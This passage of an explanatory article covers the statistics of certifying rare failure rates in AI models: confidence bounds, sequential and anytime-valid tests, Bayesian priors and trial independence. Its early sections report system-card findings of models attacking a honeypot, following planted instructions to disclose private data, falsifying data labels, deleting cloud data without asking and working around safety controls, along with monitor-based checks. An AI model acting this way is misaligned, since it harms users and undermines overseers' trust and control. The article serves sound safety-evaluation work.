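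The card also omits the number of runs behind other zeros. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking exercises and placed an easier target nearby that they were not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked this "honeypot" in 55.4 percent of runs at the highest reasoning setting, and Astra in none. In another test, the agent found a message board with instructions to take actions such as disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52 percent of runs, and Astra in none. These differences are large enough to show convincingly that Astra improved on the older model, even without exact counts, but an upper bound on Astra's own failure rate requires the number of runs.

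Rounding can also hide failures. OpenAI reports that Astra took destructive actions in 0.0 percent of cases in simulated workplaces, and gives the same figure for weakening security and circumventing restrictions. A rate of 0.0 percent can mean no failures, but two failures in 5,000 runs would also round to 0.0.

OpenAI ran the workplace tests with and without a policy on when the model should ask the user for approval. Astra disrupted services in 0.0 percent of cases without the policy and in 0.3 percent with it. The policy might have caused a few disruptions, or the difference might be chance. The percentages alone aren't enough to tell which, so a difference this small needs to be reported with the number of disruptions and test cases.

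A very high success rate can still mean many failures at deployment scale. Astra resisted 99.99 percent of attacks in which a user tried to override higher-priority instructions. OpenAI calls this test saturated, meaning that it leaves almost no room for improvement, which makes it a poor test for ranking future models. But if one attack in 10,000 still succeeds, about 100 will succeed each day against a service that faces a million such attacks daily.

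Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a note warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The honeypot test, for example, covered only two planted services in unusually hard hacking exercises. This is a sound warning about situations outside the test. The result within the test is also uncertain, to a degree that depends on the number of runs, and OpenAI could address this by reporting that number.

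When developers give counts, their tests are often larger than the public suites. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) lists several examples of counting failures by direct sampling. OpenAI checked its o1 model for deception on 100,000 synthetic prompts and flagged 0.17 percent of the answers. A 2025 study of training against scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own goals) found no deliberate misgrading by a version of o4-mini in 2,800 runs. The table shows that result alongside the two largest failure-free results for which the Astra card gives counts.

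| Result with no failures | Trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| No misgrading by a version of o4-mini | 2,800 | 0.11%, or one in 935 |
| No falsified data by Astra when told of the harm it would do | 20,000 | 0.015%, or one in 6,700 |
| No Astra actions flagged at the highest severity in simulated coding work | 54,218 | 0.0055%, or one in 18,000 |

The 20,000 runs come from Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception. Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models and checked whether Astra falsified the data labels. Astra never did so when the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. Without the explanation, it falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17 percent. A tester who used only the first prompt would have seen no failures and calculated an upper bound of 0.015 percent on the failure rate, missing the higher rate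 under the second prompt.

Those 17 failures also show the value of a large test. Apollo ran GPT-5.6 Sol only 100 times on the same task, which was enough because the model falsified labels in 36 of those runs. If Astra's true failure rate is 0.17 percent, a test of 100 runs would have had an 84 percent chance of finding no failures, and a test of 520 runs, the size of AdvBench, would have had a 41 percent chance.

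The 54,218 trials come from OpenAI's simulation of Astra's use inside the company. OpenAI took past Codex tasks by its own employees, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra produce a new final turn with simulated tools. A monitor model then scored each new turn for misaligned behavior from 0 to 4. It flagged 34 turns at level 3, for actions such as deleting cloud data without asking, and none at level 4, which is for behavior that is part of a broader misaligned plan. The bound for level 4 is therefore about 55 in a million turns. This bound applies only to turns on internal coding tasks, as judged by that monitor, and OpenAI considers the results more useful for judging internal risk than for judging the safety of public use.

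This is the largest of the three failure-free records, but it is about 28,000 times too small to certify at most one failure a day at 500 million queries a day. Even if an agent product handled only a million such turns a day, the bound from this record would allow up to 55 level-4 failures a day.

Reichherzer and colleagues show how much more testing it can take just to measure a rare failure. They trained the small open model Qwen3-8B to write code that compares secret tokens in a way that always takes the same time, so that an attacker cannot learn about the secret by timing the comparison. A failure was a plain comparison that leaks timing information. In 2,000 runs each, the original and the retrained model typically produced no failures, so the tester could not tell whether the training had helped. A few hundred thousand runs in total were enough to show that it had. A test of that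 size was practical because the failure was a single line of code that a program could grade.

Monitoring a model in use can cover many more episodes than testing it before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring inside the company caught the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions, and found no overtly malicious action or sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on tests. The card's executive summary does not give the number of completions. If the monitors checked a million and would have caught every case, the upper bound on the rate of each unseen behavior is three in a million. If they checked a billion, it is three in a billion, close to the rates that a large public service needs. By then, however, the company's staff would already have been exposed to any failures.

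## What if failures appear, testing stops early or the model is fixed and retested?

The trial counts so far are for a single test, planned in advance, that ends without a failure. But a failure may appear near the end of a long test. The developer then has to decide whether to accept a weaker bound, test longer, or fix the model and start again.

### Bounds when some trials fail

A tester can still calculate an upper bound after a failure, because Clopper and Pearson's definition works for any number of failures. When failures are rare, their number closely follows the Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected number, μ = np. After c failures, the tester finds the μ at which c or fewer failures would have a probability of 5 percent,

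e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2 + … + μ^c/c!) = 0.05

and divides it by n. With c = 0 this is the rule of three again. Particle Data Group's *Statistics* (2026), a reference for physicists who count rare events, lists the solutions: 3.00, 4.74, 6.30, 7.75 and 9.15 for zero to four failures.

One failure in 3 million trials therefore gives a bound of 4.74 / 3 million, or about 1.6 in a million, compared with one in a million for no failures. As failures accumulate, the bound moves closer to the observed rate. GPT-6 Astra had 17 falsifications in 10,000 runs, an observed rate of 0.17 percent with an upper bound of 0.25 percent.

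*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact binomial version of this bound to test a vendor's control software when the buyer can't inspect its workings. The buyer accepts the software if the bound is below the highest failure rate the buyer can tolerate, even if some test episodes failed.

### The chance that a good system passes

The 5 percent limit protects the public from bad systems, but a test that allows no failures also rejects many good ones. A system with an expected μ failures over the whole test passes with probability e^(−μ), so it needs a μ of 0.105 to pass nine times in ten. A system at the target rate has a μ of 3.00, so the good system's failure rate has to be about 28 times lower than the target rate.

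Allowing a few failures makes the test fairer to good systems but also longer.

| Failures allowed | Trials for a target of one in a million | How many times better than the target a system must be to pass nine times in ten | Chance of passing at half the target rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 28 | 22% |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 8.9 | 31% |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 5.7 | 39% |
| 5 | 10.5 million | 3.3 | 57% |

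At the prices in the last section, allowing five failures raises the cost of this test from $72,000 to about $250,000 for short chat answers. That is probably cheaper than making the model eight times safer. For long agent episodes, the cost rises from $80 million to $279 million.

Lee (2026) faced this choice in November 2026, in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*. Lee had a small language model read long streams of events, or "windows", and counted a window as failed if the model misread any of its roughly 43,700 events. Lee wanted to show with 95 percent confidence that the window failure rate was below 1 percent, which takes 299 windows with no failures or 473 with one.

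The first run had no failures in 299 windows. Lee then repeated the test on a fresh machine with 299 new windows, and one failed because the model misread a single event. The bound rose to 1.58 percent, so the second run missed the target. Lee planned a separate run of 473 windows, which could meet the target even with one failure. One window failed, and the bound was 0.999 percent, so this run met the target.

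### Why a tester cannot simply keep going

Lee could have saved time by adding 174 windows to the failed run instead of starting again. If all 174 had passed, the total would have been one failure in 473 windows, the same as in the separate run. But the bound would no longer have been valid at 95 percent, because the tester would have decided to continue after seeing the first result.

Suppose a system's failure rate is exactly one in a million, and the tester plans 3 million trials. The system has a 5 percent chance of no failures and a 15 percent chance of exactly one. If the tester extends the test to 4.74 million trials in total after one failure, the system has a 17 percent chance of completing the extra trials without another. This adds 2.6 percentage points, so the system now passes 7.6 percent of the time. If the tester is willing to extend again after a second failure, to 6.30 million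 trials in total, the system passes 9.4 percent of the time. With up to four extensions, it passes 11.9 percent of the time.

Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, point out that if a tester keeps recalculating ordinary intervals, one of them will eventually exclude the true value with probability one. They found this mistake in most earlier work in their field, which uses simulated runs to check systems that behave partly at random. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, describe the everyday version, in which a team watches a reliability dashboard and ships the product when the number looks good.

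One exception is that a tester can check a clean record as often as desired and stop at any point before the first failure. The bound 3/n falls below the true rate p only if the system gets through about 3/p trials without failing, and the chance of that is 5 percent however often the tester looks. If the money runs out after 2 million clean trials, the tester can report a bound of 1.5 in a million. The bound becomes unreliable if the tester continues after a failure and still uses the constants for a fixed test.

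Lee's last run avoided this problem because it used new windows and a sample size chosen in advance. Even so, a model that is retested after failing has two chances to pass. With a window failure rate of exactly 1 percent, it would pass one of the two tests nearly 10 percent of the time. Lee reported every run separately, so readers can account for the extra attempt.

### Tests that allow early stopping

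Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, lets the tester decide after every trial whether to stop. It compares two failure rates, the target p0 and a much lower rate p1. The tester keeps a running likelihood ratio for p1 against p0, multiplying it by (1 − p1)/(1 − p0) after each success and by p1/p0 after each failure. The system passes if the ratio reaches an upper limit and fails if the ratio drops to a lower one.

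Let α be the acceptable chance of passing a system at p0, and β the acceptable chance of rejecting one at p1. Wald's usual limits, which *AgentAssay* (2026) uses to test AI agents, are (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α). With α = 5 percent and β = 10 percent, they are 18 and 0.105. Because these limits are approximate, a system at the target rate in the example below would pass about 5.3 percent of the time, slightly more than the 5 percent allowed. Using limits of 1/α = 20 and β = 0.1 instead keeps the two error rates from exceeding α and β.

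Suppose the target is one failure in 1,000 trials and the lower rate is one in 10,000. Each pass multiplies the ratio by about 1.0009, and each failure divides it by 10. A run with one failure might go like this:

| Trial | What has happened | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1,499 | No failures so far | 3.86 |
| 1,500 | First failure | 0.39 |
| 3,000 | No further failures | 1.49 |
| 5,885 | No further failures | 20.0, so the system passes |

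With no failures, the system would have passed after 3,327 trials. A second failure by trial 2,559 would have lowered the ratio to 0.1 or less and ended the test in rejection.

If a system fails once in 10,000 trials, this sequential test passes it about 96 percent of the time, after an average of roughly 4,100 trials. A fixed test of 2,995 trials that allows no failures passes it 74 percent of the time, and one of about 4,740 trials that allows one failure passes it 92 percent. For a system at the target failure rate, the sequential test ends after about 2,200 trials on average, usually by rejecting the system.

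The savings can be much larger when failures are common. *AgentAssay* gives the example of an agent that should succeed 90 percent of the time but may have dropped to 80 percent. A fixed test takes about 109 trials, while the sequential test takes an average of 52 if the agent is still at 90 percent and 34 if it has dropped. A very good system can't get the same saving when the test is certifying a rare failure rate. The earlier proof shows that, for a target of one in 1,000, any valid test that always passes a perfect system needs at least 2,995 trials to pass it. Sequential testing mainly helps by rejecting bad systems early and by letting good ones still pass after an unlucky failure.

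Wald's test requires the tester to choose p1 in advance, but a confidence sequence does not. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) defines a confidence sequence as a series of intervals, one after each trial, with a stated probability, such as 95 percent, that all of them contain the true value. The tester can therefore check the results after every trial and stop for any reason.

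Statisticians often explain the method as a betting game. A gambler starts with $1 and bets on each trial that the system will pass, at odds that would be fair if the system failed exactly at the target rate. If the true rate is at or above the target, the gambler can't expect to profit, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. Reaching $20 is therefore good evidence that the true rate is below the target. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that the likelihood ratio in Wald's test equals the gambler's money for one particular size of bet. A gambler who doesn't know which size is best can split the $1 among bets of many sizes.

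*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) divides the stake evenly across bet sizes. Applying this division to a fixed, small failure rate gives the constants in the right-hand column below.

| Failures so far | Constant if the tester fixed the number of trials in advance | Constant if the tester can stop at any time |
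|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 4.51 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 6.85 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 8.85 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 10.69 |
| 4 | 9.15 | 12.42 |

Being able to stop at any time, with any number of failures, requires about 50 percent more trials if there are no failures and 36 percent more if there are four. In simulations by Bhardwaj and colleagues, a betting test of this general kind kept the rate of false certificates within its guaranteed limit. They generated 8,000 streams of 500 tasks for a system exactly at the limit of acceptability, checked the result after every task and tried six bet sizes. At most 4.71 percent of the streams led to a false certificate at any bet size.

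Some confidence sequences are far too loose for rare failures. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one whose width shrinks roughly as 1/√n, even when no trial fails. Certifying a failure rate of one in 1,000 with it would take about 3.4 million failure-free trials, compared with about 4,500 for the betting method.

Other early-stopping tools offer a safeguard but not this kind of guarantee. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) warns that a test may end before a rare but important event appears, and describes software that delays stopping when a model's estimated success rate is below 1 percent. This helps testers looking for a rare ability. A model that almost never fails has a success rate near 100 percent, so testers looking for rare failures would have to count each failure as a "success" for the delay to apply.

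### Fixing the model and testing again

After a serious failure, the developer will usually try to fix the model. The repaired model has its own failure rate, so the count of trials restarts at zero.

Lee did this with another model, which had failed on 30 of 299 windows, mostly by misreading events near the end. After Lee added training examples for those positions, the new version failed on 3 of 299 windows, but the upper bound on its failure rate was 2.6 percent, still above the 1 percent target.

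Restarting the count gives a valid bound for any one version, but a developer who keeps retesting can get a bad model through. Suppose the repairs change nothing and the model's failure rate stays exactly at the target. The model has a 5 percent chance of passing each new test, so its chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts is 1 − 0.95^14, or 51 percent. Failed attempts are fairly short, because a test that allows no failures can end at the first one. For a target of one in a million, getting such a model through would take about 19 million trials on average, including the failed attempts.

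Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied this problem after discussions about a nuclear reactor's shutdown software. The target was one failure in 1,000 demands at 99 percent confidence, which takes 4,603 demands without a failure. If the software failed once and testers left it unchanged, 6,636 demands with that one failure would support the same bound. But a regulator would not accept software with a known fault, so the developer had to fix it. One proposal was to repeat the same test on the repaired software.

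Littlewood and Wright considered this too lenient after an early failure, which suggests that the software is poor. One of their rules counts all demands since testing began and, after one failure, requires a total of 6,635. Software that fails on demand 1,000 then needs another 5,635 without a failure. But software that fails on demand 4,602 needs only 2,033 more, fewer than if the count had restarted. They preferred a second rule, based on the probability of a future period without failures, because it always makes the next test longer. In one version, software that fails on demand 4,602 needs another 4,627 without a failure.

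Both rules assume that the repair leaves the failure rate unchanged. This is cautious if the repair helped, and more cautious than the reliability-growth models that engineers use to account for improvements from repairs. But a repair can also introduce a worse fault, and Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that their rules don't account for this. Restarting the count does account for it, because every trial in the new test uses the repaired version.

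A developer can restart the count and still limit the total chance of a false pass to 5 percent by dividing that allowance among the attempts. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) divides an error allowance among successive sample sizes in proportion to 1/n². Applied to retests, the same schedule would allow a 3.0 percent chance of a false pass on the first test, 0.76 percent on the second and 0.34 percent on the third, and the total would never exceed 5 percent however many tests followed. The constants for a test with no failures would be 3.49, 4.88 and 5.69, so the first test would take 17 percent more trials than usual and the third almost twice as many.

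Li and colleagues instead bound the probability that the next session will contain a type of failure that testers haven't seen, so known failures no longer count against the system. A developer can treat a failure as already seen if an existing fix would prevent it. Testing can then continue after failures, but the result is useful only if the fixes work and don't cause new problems.

This can take far more testing than a clean record would. Li and colleagues tried the method on records of real coding-agent sessions, with failures sorted into 538 categories. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that the chance of a new type of failure was below 10 percent. By comparison, 29 trials without a failure would support a 10 percent bound on the overall failure rate. The method needed more sessions because about 15 percent of them contained a failure, so testers had to see many of the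 categories before the chance of a new one dropped far enough. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method also treats mild and catastrophic new failures alike.

### Many kinds of failure

A developer may want separate bounds for many kinds of failure, from privacy leaks to instructions for making weapons. If it calculates 100 bounds at 95 percent confidence, up to five could be wrong on average. To be 95 percent confident that all 100 are right, it can divide the allowed 5 percent chance of error equally, leaving 0.05 percent for each bound. This method, called the Bonferroni correction, works because the chance that at least one bound is wrong can't exceed the sum of the separate chances.

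For a category with no failures, the constant rises from ln(1/0.05) = 3.0 to ln(1/0.0005) = 7.6. Certifying each of the 100 categories at one in a million therefore takes 7.6 million trials instead of 3 million. The same 7.6 million trials can be used for all the categories, because the grader can check every answer for every kind of failure.

The correction is unnecessary if the developer decides in advance to certify the model only when no failure of any kind appears. Then 3/n bounds the combined rate of all 100 kinds, which is at least as high as the rate of any single kind. But one mild failure would prevent certification in every category.

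Developers also tend to add categories as they discover new problems. If they divide the 5 percent among only the current categories, each addition weakens all the existing bounds. Bhardwaj and colleagues faced a similar problem with a different set of bounds, and one of their solutions was to divide the allowance in advance among the largest set they might use. A developer with 100 categories that plans for 200 would use a constant of 8.3 instead of 7.6, and could later add 100 more without changing the existing bounds.

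## How far can prior belief reduce the number?

All the bounds so far use only test results. A developer may have other reasons to think a model is safe, such as the record of earlier models. Bayesian statistics expresses these reasons as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates before the test, and updates it with the results. This gives a probability for one particular system, such as a 95 percent chance that its failure rate is below one in a million.

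### Beta priors

The usual prior for a failure rate is the beta distribution. It has two parameters, a and b, and its density is proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1).

Multiplying the prior by (1 − p)^n, the probability that all n episodes pass, gives another beta distribution, with b + n in place of b. Each failure would instead add 1 to a. The parameters therefore act like the results of an imaginary earlier test with a failures and b passes.

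Under the uniform prior, with a = b = 1, all failure rates from 0 to 1 are equally plausible. After n clean trials, the probability that the failure rate is below x is 1 − (1 − x)^(n + 1). Setting this to 95 percent gives a bound of about 3/n, the same as the rule of three. Jeffreys' prior, another common default, has a = b = ½ and gives a bound of 1.92/n. The third prior in the table is only an illustration.

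| Prior | Probability before the test that the rate is below one in a million | 95% bound after n clean trials | Clean trials for a bound of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (a = b = 1) | 0.0001% | 3.00/n | 3.0 million |
| Jeffreys (a = b = ½) | 0.06% | 1.92/n | 1.9 million |
| a = 0.1, b = 1 | 25% | 0.58/n | 0.6 million |

The third prior needs a fifth as many trials as the uniform one, without any new evidence, and reducing a would lower the number further. This is consistent with the earlier proof that a valid 95 percent confidence bound can't be much below 3/n. A system with a failure rate just above 1.92/n still completes n trials without a failure 15 percent of the time, more than the 5 percent a valid bound allows. Jeffreys' prior gives the lower figure of 1.92/n because it assumes in advance that very low rates are more plausible than they are under the uniform prior.

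In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) warn that both default priors can be dangerously optimistic when a test has few or no failures. With so little data, the result depends heavily on the shape of the prior, which the tester may have chosen only for convenience.

### Predicting the next clean run

A developer usually wants to know how the system will behave after the test. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, define a model's reliability as the probability that it completes a given number of future tasks without a failure. With a uniform prior and n clean trials, the chance of N further clean queries is

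∫(1 − p)^(n + N) dp / ∫(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1)/(n + N + 1),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. For a single further query this is (n + 1)/(n + 2), the rule of succession, which Laplace used in the 18th century to calculate the chance that the sun would rise the next day. For N = n it is just over one half, so a clean test predicts an equally long clean run only at even odds.

After 3 million clean trials, the service with 500 million queries a day would have a 0.6 percent chance of a day without failures. After 1.5 billion, the chance would be 75 percent. A 99 percent chance of a year without failures would take about 18 trillion clean trials, or 99 years of traffic. That is a third of the 54 trillion calculated earlier, because the earlier figure required 95 percent confidence that the chance of a failure that year was below 1 percent, while the Bayesian figure averages over all the failure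 rates that remain plausible.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) derives the matching result for software that runs continuously. If every hourly failure rate is equally plausible before testing, then after t0 hours without a failure, the chance of a further t hours without one is t0/(t0 + t). A 50% chance of running another billion hours without failure therefore requires a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years on one machine.

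### How strong must the prior be?

Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged that this prior was unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about their software. They asked what an engineer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that the software had a 50 percent chance of surviving another million. In one of their examples, the engineer already gave it a 45.8 percent chance of surviving a million hours, and the test raised that to 50 percent. They concluded that anyone who is very confident after a modest test must have been very confident before it.

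The reason applies to any prior. The chance of a clean future after a clean test equals the prior chance that both would be clean, divided by the prior chance that the test would be. In the example, the engineer gave the software a 92 percent chance of passing, so a pass could raise confidence in a clean future by a factor of at most 1/0.92.

A clean test raises confidence more for someone who expected a failure. With a different prior from the same family, an engineer could start with a 25 percent chance of the software surviving a million hours and still reach 50 percent after 1,000 hours without a failure. But that engineer would have to begin by giving the software only an even chance of getting through those 1,000 hours. Few developers would be so pessimistic about a model they were about to release.

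Littlewood and Strigini also doubted that a good development process could justify a strong prior. Suppose a company used the same process for ten products and all met their reliability targets. By the rule of succession, the chance that the next one will meet its target is 11/12, or 92 percent. Even this figure assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones and that the company knows the old ones succeeded. An AI developer with a target failure rate of one in a billion would need evidence that its earlier models had met that target, and none of the published test results described earlier comes close to providing it.

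### Taking the worst prior

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, does not require a complete prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that an engineer may be able to defend one statement, such as 80 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, but not a whole distribution. The method considers every prior consistent with that statement and reports the least favorable result.

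Suppose the developer has confidence θ that the failure rate is at or below a goal g, which is stricter than the target rate u. After a clean record, the worst prior puts all the good systems exactly at g, where they are most likely to fail the test. It puts all the bad ones just above u, where they are most likely to pass. The probability that the system meets the target is then at least

θ(1 − g)^n / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − u)^n].

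Reaching 95 percent posterior confidence takes about ln(19(1 − θ)/θ)/(u − g) clean trials. The table uses a target u of one in 10,000 and a goal g of one in 100,000.

| Confidence before the test that the goal is met | Clean trials for 95% confidence in the target |
|---|---|
| 25% | 44,900 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 75% | 20,500 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

The ordinary confidence bound takes 29,956 trials, so the developer saves trials only if its initial confidence is above about 56 percent. The comparison is rough, since a 95 percent confidence level and a 95 percent posterior probability have different meanings.

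The saving is also a fixed fraction of the trials at any given level of confidence. With a target of one in a billion, a goal of one in 10 billion and 75 percent initial confidence, the test still needs about 2 billion clean trials. If the developer can run only 3 million, it has to start with 94.99 percent confidence to reach 95 percent.

The details of a prior chosen for convenience can reduce the required number of tests by more than is obvious. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) considered a claim that software has a 99 percent chance of handling its next 46 demands. Under a uniform prior, supporting this claim takes 4,602 clean demands. They then kept only the uniform prior's probabilities for three broad ranges of failure rates and used the worst prior consistent with them. The number rose to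 between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where they divided the ranges.

The increase comes from the widest range. The uniform prior spreads most of its probability over high failure rates, which a short test can rule out. In the case that takes about 47,000 demands, the worst prior puts 99.99 percent of its probability on a single rate of about one in 4,200, which takes a much longer test to rule out.

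The worst prior also depends on the claim, so a prior that is cautious for bounding the failure rate may not be cautious for predicting the next clean run. Salako and Muhammad (2026) found a related problem with coarse records in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. Records of driving software that count failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers can support dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

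### The possibility of no faults

A different prior belief can support much longer predictions. Suppose there is some probability f that the software has no faults capable of causing the failure. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, write the chance of surviving N demands as

f + (1 − f)(1 − q)^N,

where q is the failure rate if the software does have faults. The second term shrinks as N grows, but the first does not. If f is 99 percent, the software has at least a 99 percent chance of never failing, however many demands it receives.

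A test with no failures improves on that minimum only for a limited period. The table compares a uniform prior with a 90 percent prior probability of no faults, using the worst possible value of q.

| Future queries, as a multiple of the clean test | Chance of no failure, uniform prior | Chance of no failure, 90% prior probability of no faults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | at least 97.4% |
| 10 | 9% | at least 92.7% |
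| 1,000 | 0.1% | at least 90.1% |

Rushby and colleagues think this explains how regulators can certify aircraft software after perhaps 1,000 test flights, even though that type of aircraft may make hundreds of millions of flights. The test flights only have to support the first months of service with a small fleet. The record from those months then supports expanding the fleet. An AI developer could release a model gradually in the same way, but it would need to detect failures in real use and justify the initial 90 percent.

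A single failure invalidates the argument because it proves that the software has a fault. If the assessor has stated no belief about how bad a faulty system might be, the worst-case chance of future success then falls to zero. Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper shows that the assessor needs further beliefs about faulty systems to conclude anything after a failure.

Small doubts about the test can also limit how much confidence it provides. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers the possibility that one pass makes another more likely, perhaps because the test cases are too easy or the grader misses failures. Suppose an assessor is 70 percent confident that a reactor's protection software has no faults, but sees a 5 percent chance of such dependence. In the worst case, no number of failure-free tests can raise the assessor's confidence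 that the software meets its reliability target above about 93 percent.

If the assessor believes that the failure rate is low but not that it may be zero, confidence in the system eventually falls as episodes without a failure accumulate. Even a good system should have failed by then, so a flawed test becomes the more likely explanation.

### Can these beliefs be justified for a neural network?

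The argument for zero faults suits software simple enough for engineers to check completely. Salako and Zhao apply it to reactor protection systems but reject it for self-driving software, because such software relies on imperfect machine learning to perform a complex task.

The case is at least as weak for a language model. A model that samples from its full output distribution gives every possible answer some probability, so its failure rate can't be exactly zero. The repeated sampling by Angell and colleagues, described earlier, shows that this matters in practice. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues add that language models have no specification, so what counts as a failure is often defined only informally.

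Zhao, Banks and colleagues tried to adapt the idea to neural networks. They divided a network's error into a part that comes from ambiguity in the task and parts that better design and training could in principle remove. Developers might then have some confidence that the removable parts are zero. But a network that is perfect in this sense would still make the errors that come from ambiguity in the task.

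They also described a way to justify the weaker belief that the failure rate is below a goal. A verification tool can sometimes prove that a network gives the same answer for all inputs within a small distance of one it handles correctly. If these safe regions cover all but one in 10,000 of the inputs the network will receive, its failure rate is at most one in 10,000. The assessor's confidence in this bound depends on whether the tool works and whether nearby inputs have the same correct answer.

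The paper illustrates this with inputs along a single line, and Zhao, Banks and colleagues say that justifying a number for the assessor's confidence is an open challenge. The method looks hopeless for a chatbot at present, because prompts can be thousands of words long and changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request.

A strong prior is more realistic when something other than the network prevents the failure. Zhao, Salako and colleagues give the example of safety monitors in self-driving cars, which can be simple enough for conventional verification. Similarly, an AI agent might have to make all its payments through a short program that rejects any above a fixed limit. By checking that program, engineers could justify high confidence that the agent will not exceed the limit. This approach would not work for dangerous answers about chemistry, because no comparably simple program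 can recognize all of them.

### Reporting the strength of the evidence

A developer can avoid choosing a prior by reporting only how far the test should change anyone's beliefs. For a higher failure rate p1 and a lower one p0, the likelihood ratio of a clean record is

((1 − p1)/(1 − p0))^n.

The odds of the higher rate after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. Kaur's example, described earlier, has 520 clean prompts and rates of 10^-3 and 5 × 10^-4. The ratio is 0.77, so the clean record divides the odds by 1.30. One failure in the 520 prompts would be stronger evidence, because it would multiply the odds by 1.54.

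This changes when failures are more common. The table gives the ratios for 520 prompts when the lower rate is half the higher one.

| Higher failure rate | Clean record | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 5 × 10^-3 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 10^-3 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 10^-4 | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 10^-5 | 0.997 | 1.995 |

Kaur calculates that a clean record and one failure are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about ln(2)/n, which is 1.33 × 10^-3 for 520 prompts and 6.93 × 10^-6 for 100,000. At that rate, the test would produce 0.69 failures on average. If the higher rate is above ln(2)/n, the clean record is stronger evidence.

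In the top two rows, though, both a clean record and a single failure favor the lower rate. At a rate of 1 percent, a tester would expect about five failures in 520 prompts, so seeing only one is reassuring. A clean record lowers the odds of the higher rate by more than a single failure raises them only when the higher rate is between about 1.3 and 2.7 in 1,000. For much rarer failures, 520 clean prompts change the odds almost not at all, while one failure nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate.

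How much evidence a developer needs depends on its initial odds and on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks the two rates equally likely and regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. A test without failures then has to reduce the odds of the higher rate by a factor of 100. If the lower rate is again half the higher one, this takes 9,204 prompts for a higher rate of 10^-3 and 92,097 for 10^-4. By the same rule, someone who already considers the lower rate 100 times as likely as the higher one needs no test.

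Skilled attackers may provide strong evidence with far fewer trials. Kaur imagines a red-teaming campaign that would succeed against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Getting the same reduction from ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 of them without a failure, assuming failure rates of 10^-3 for an unsafe model and 5 × 10^-4 for a safe one. If the campaign would also succeed against 85 percent of safe models, its failure reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

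These percentages are illustrative, and developers would have to measure the real ones on models already known to be safe or unsafe. The calculation also assumes that the new model, if unsafe, would be as easy to break as the known unsafe ones. That assumption is itself a prior belief, and it rules out the flawed copy from the earlier proof, which fails so rarely that a skilled attacker would probably miss the flaw too.

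## What counts as one independent trial?

Every bound so far depends on n, the number of independent trials. If the tester draws a new query for each trial and samples one answer, n is the number of queries drawn. The 3/n bound then holds however unevenly failures are spread over queries. If one query in 1,000 always causes a failure and the others never do, each draw has a one in 1,000 chance of failure, the same as if every query failed once in 1,000 answers.

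Testers overcount independent trials when they reuse material, for example by sampling many answers to each query, writing many prompts from one template or grading many turns of one conversation. Results from the same source tend to be alike, so the test has fewer independent trials than answers.

### One thousand queries with 100 answers each

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 queries, samples 100 answers to each, and finds no failures in the 100,000 answers.

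If failures are pure chance, with the same probability p on every query, each answer is an independent trial. The chance of seeing no failures in 100,000 answers is (1 − p)^100,000, and if none occur, the 95% upper confidence bound on p is about 3/100,000.

If a few queries always fail and the rest never do, asking a query 100 times gives no more information than asking it once. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − p)^1,000, and the bound is 3/1,000. For the service with 500 million queries a day, that bound allows up to 1.5 million failures a day instead of 15,000.

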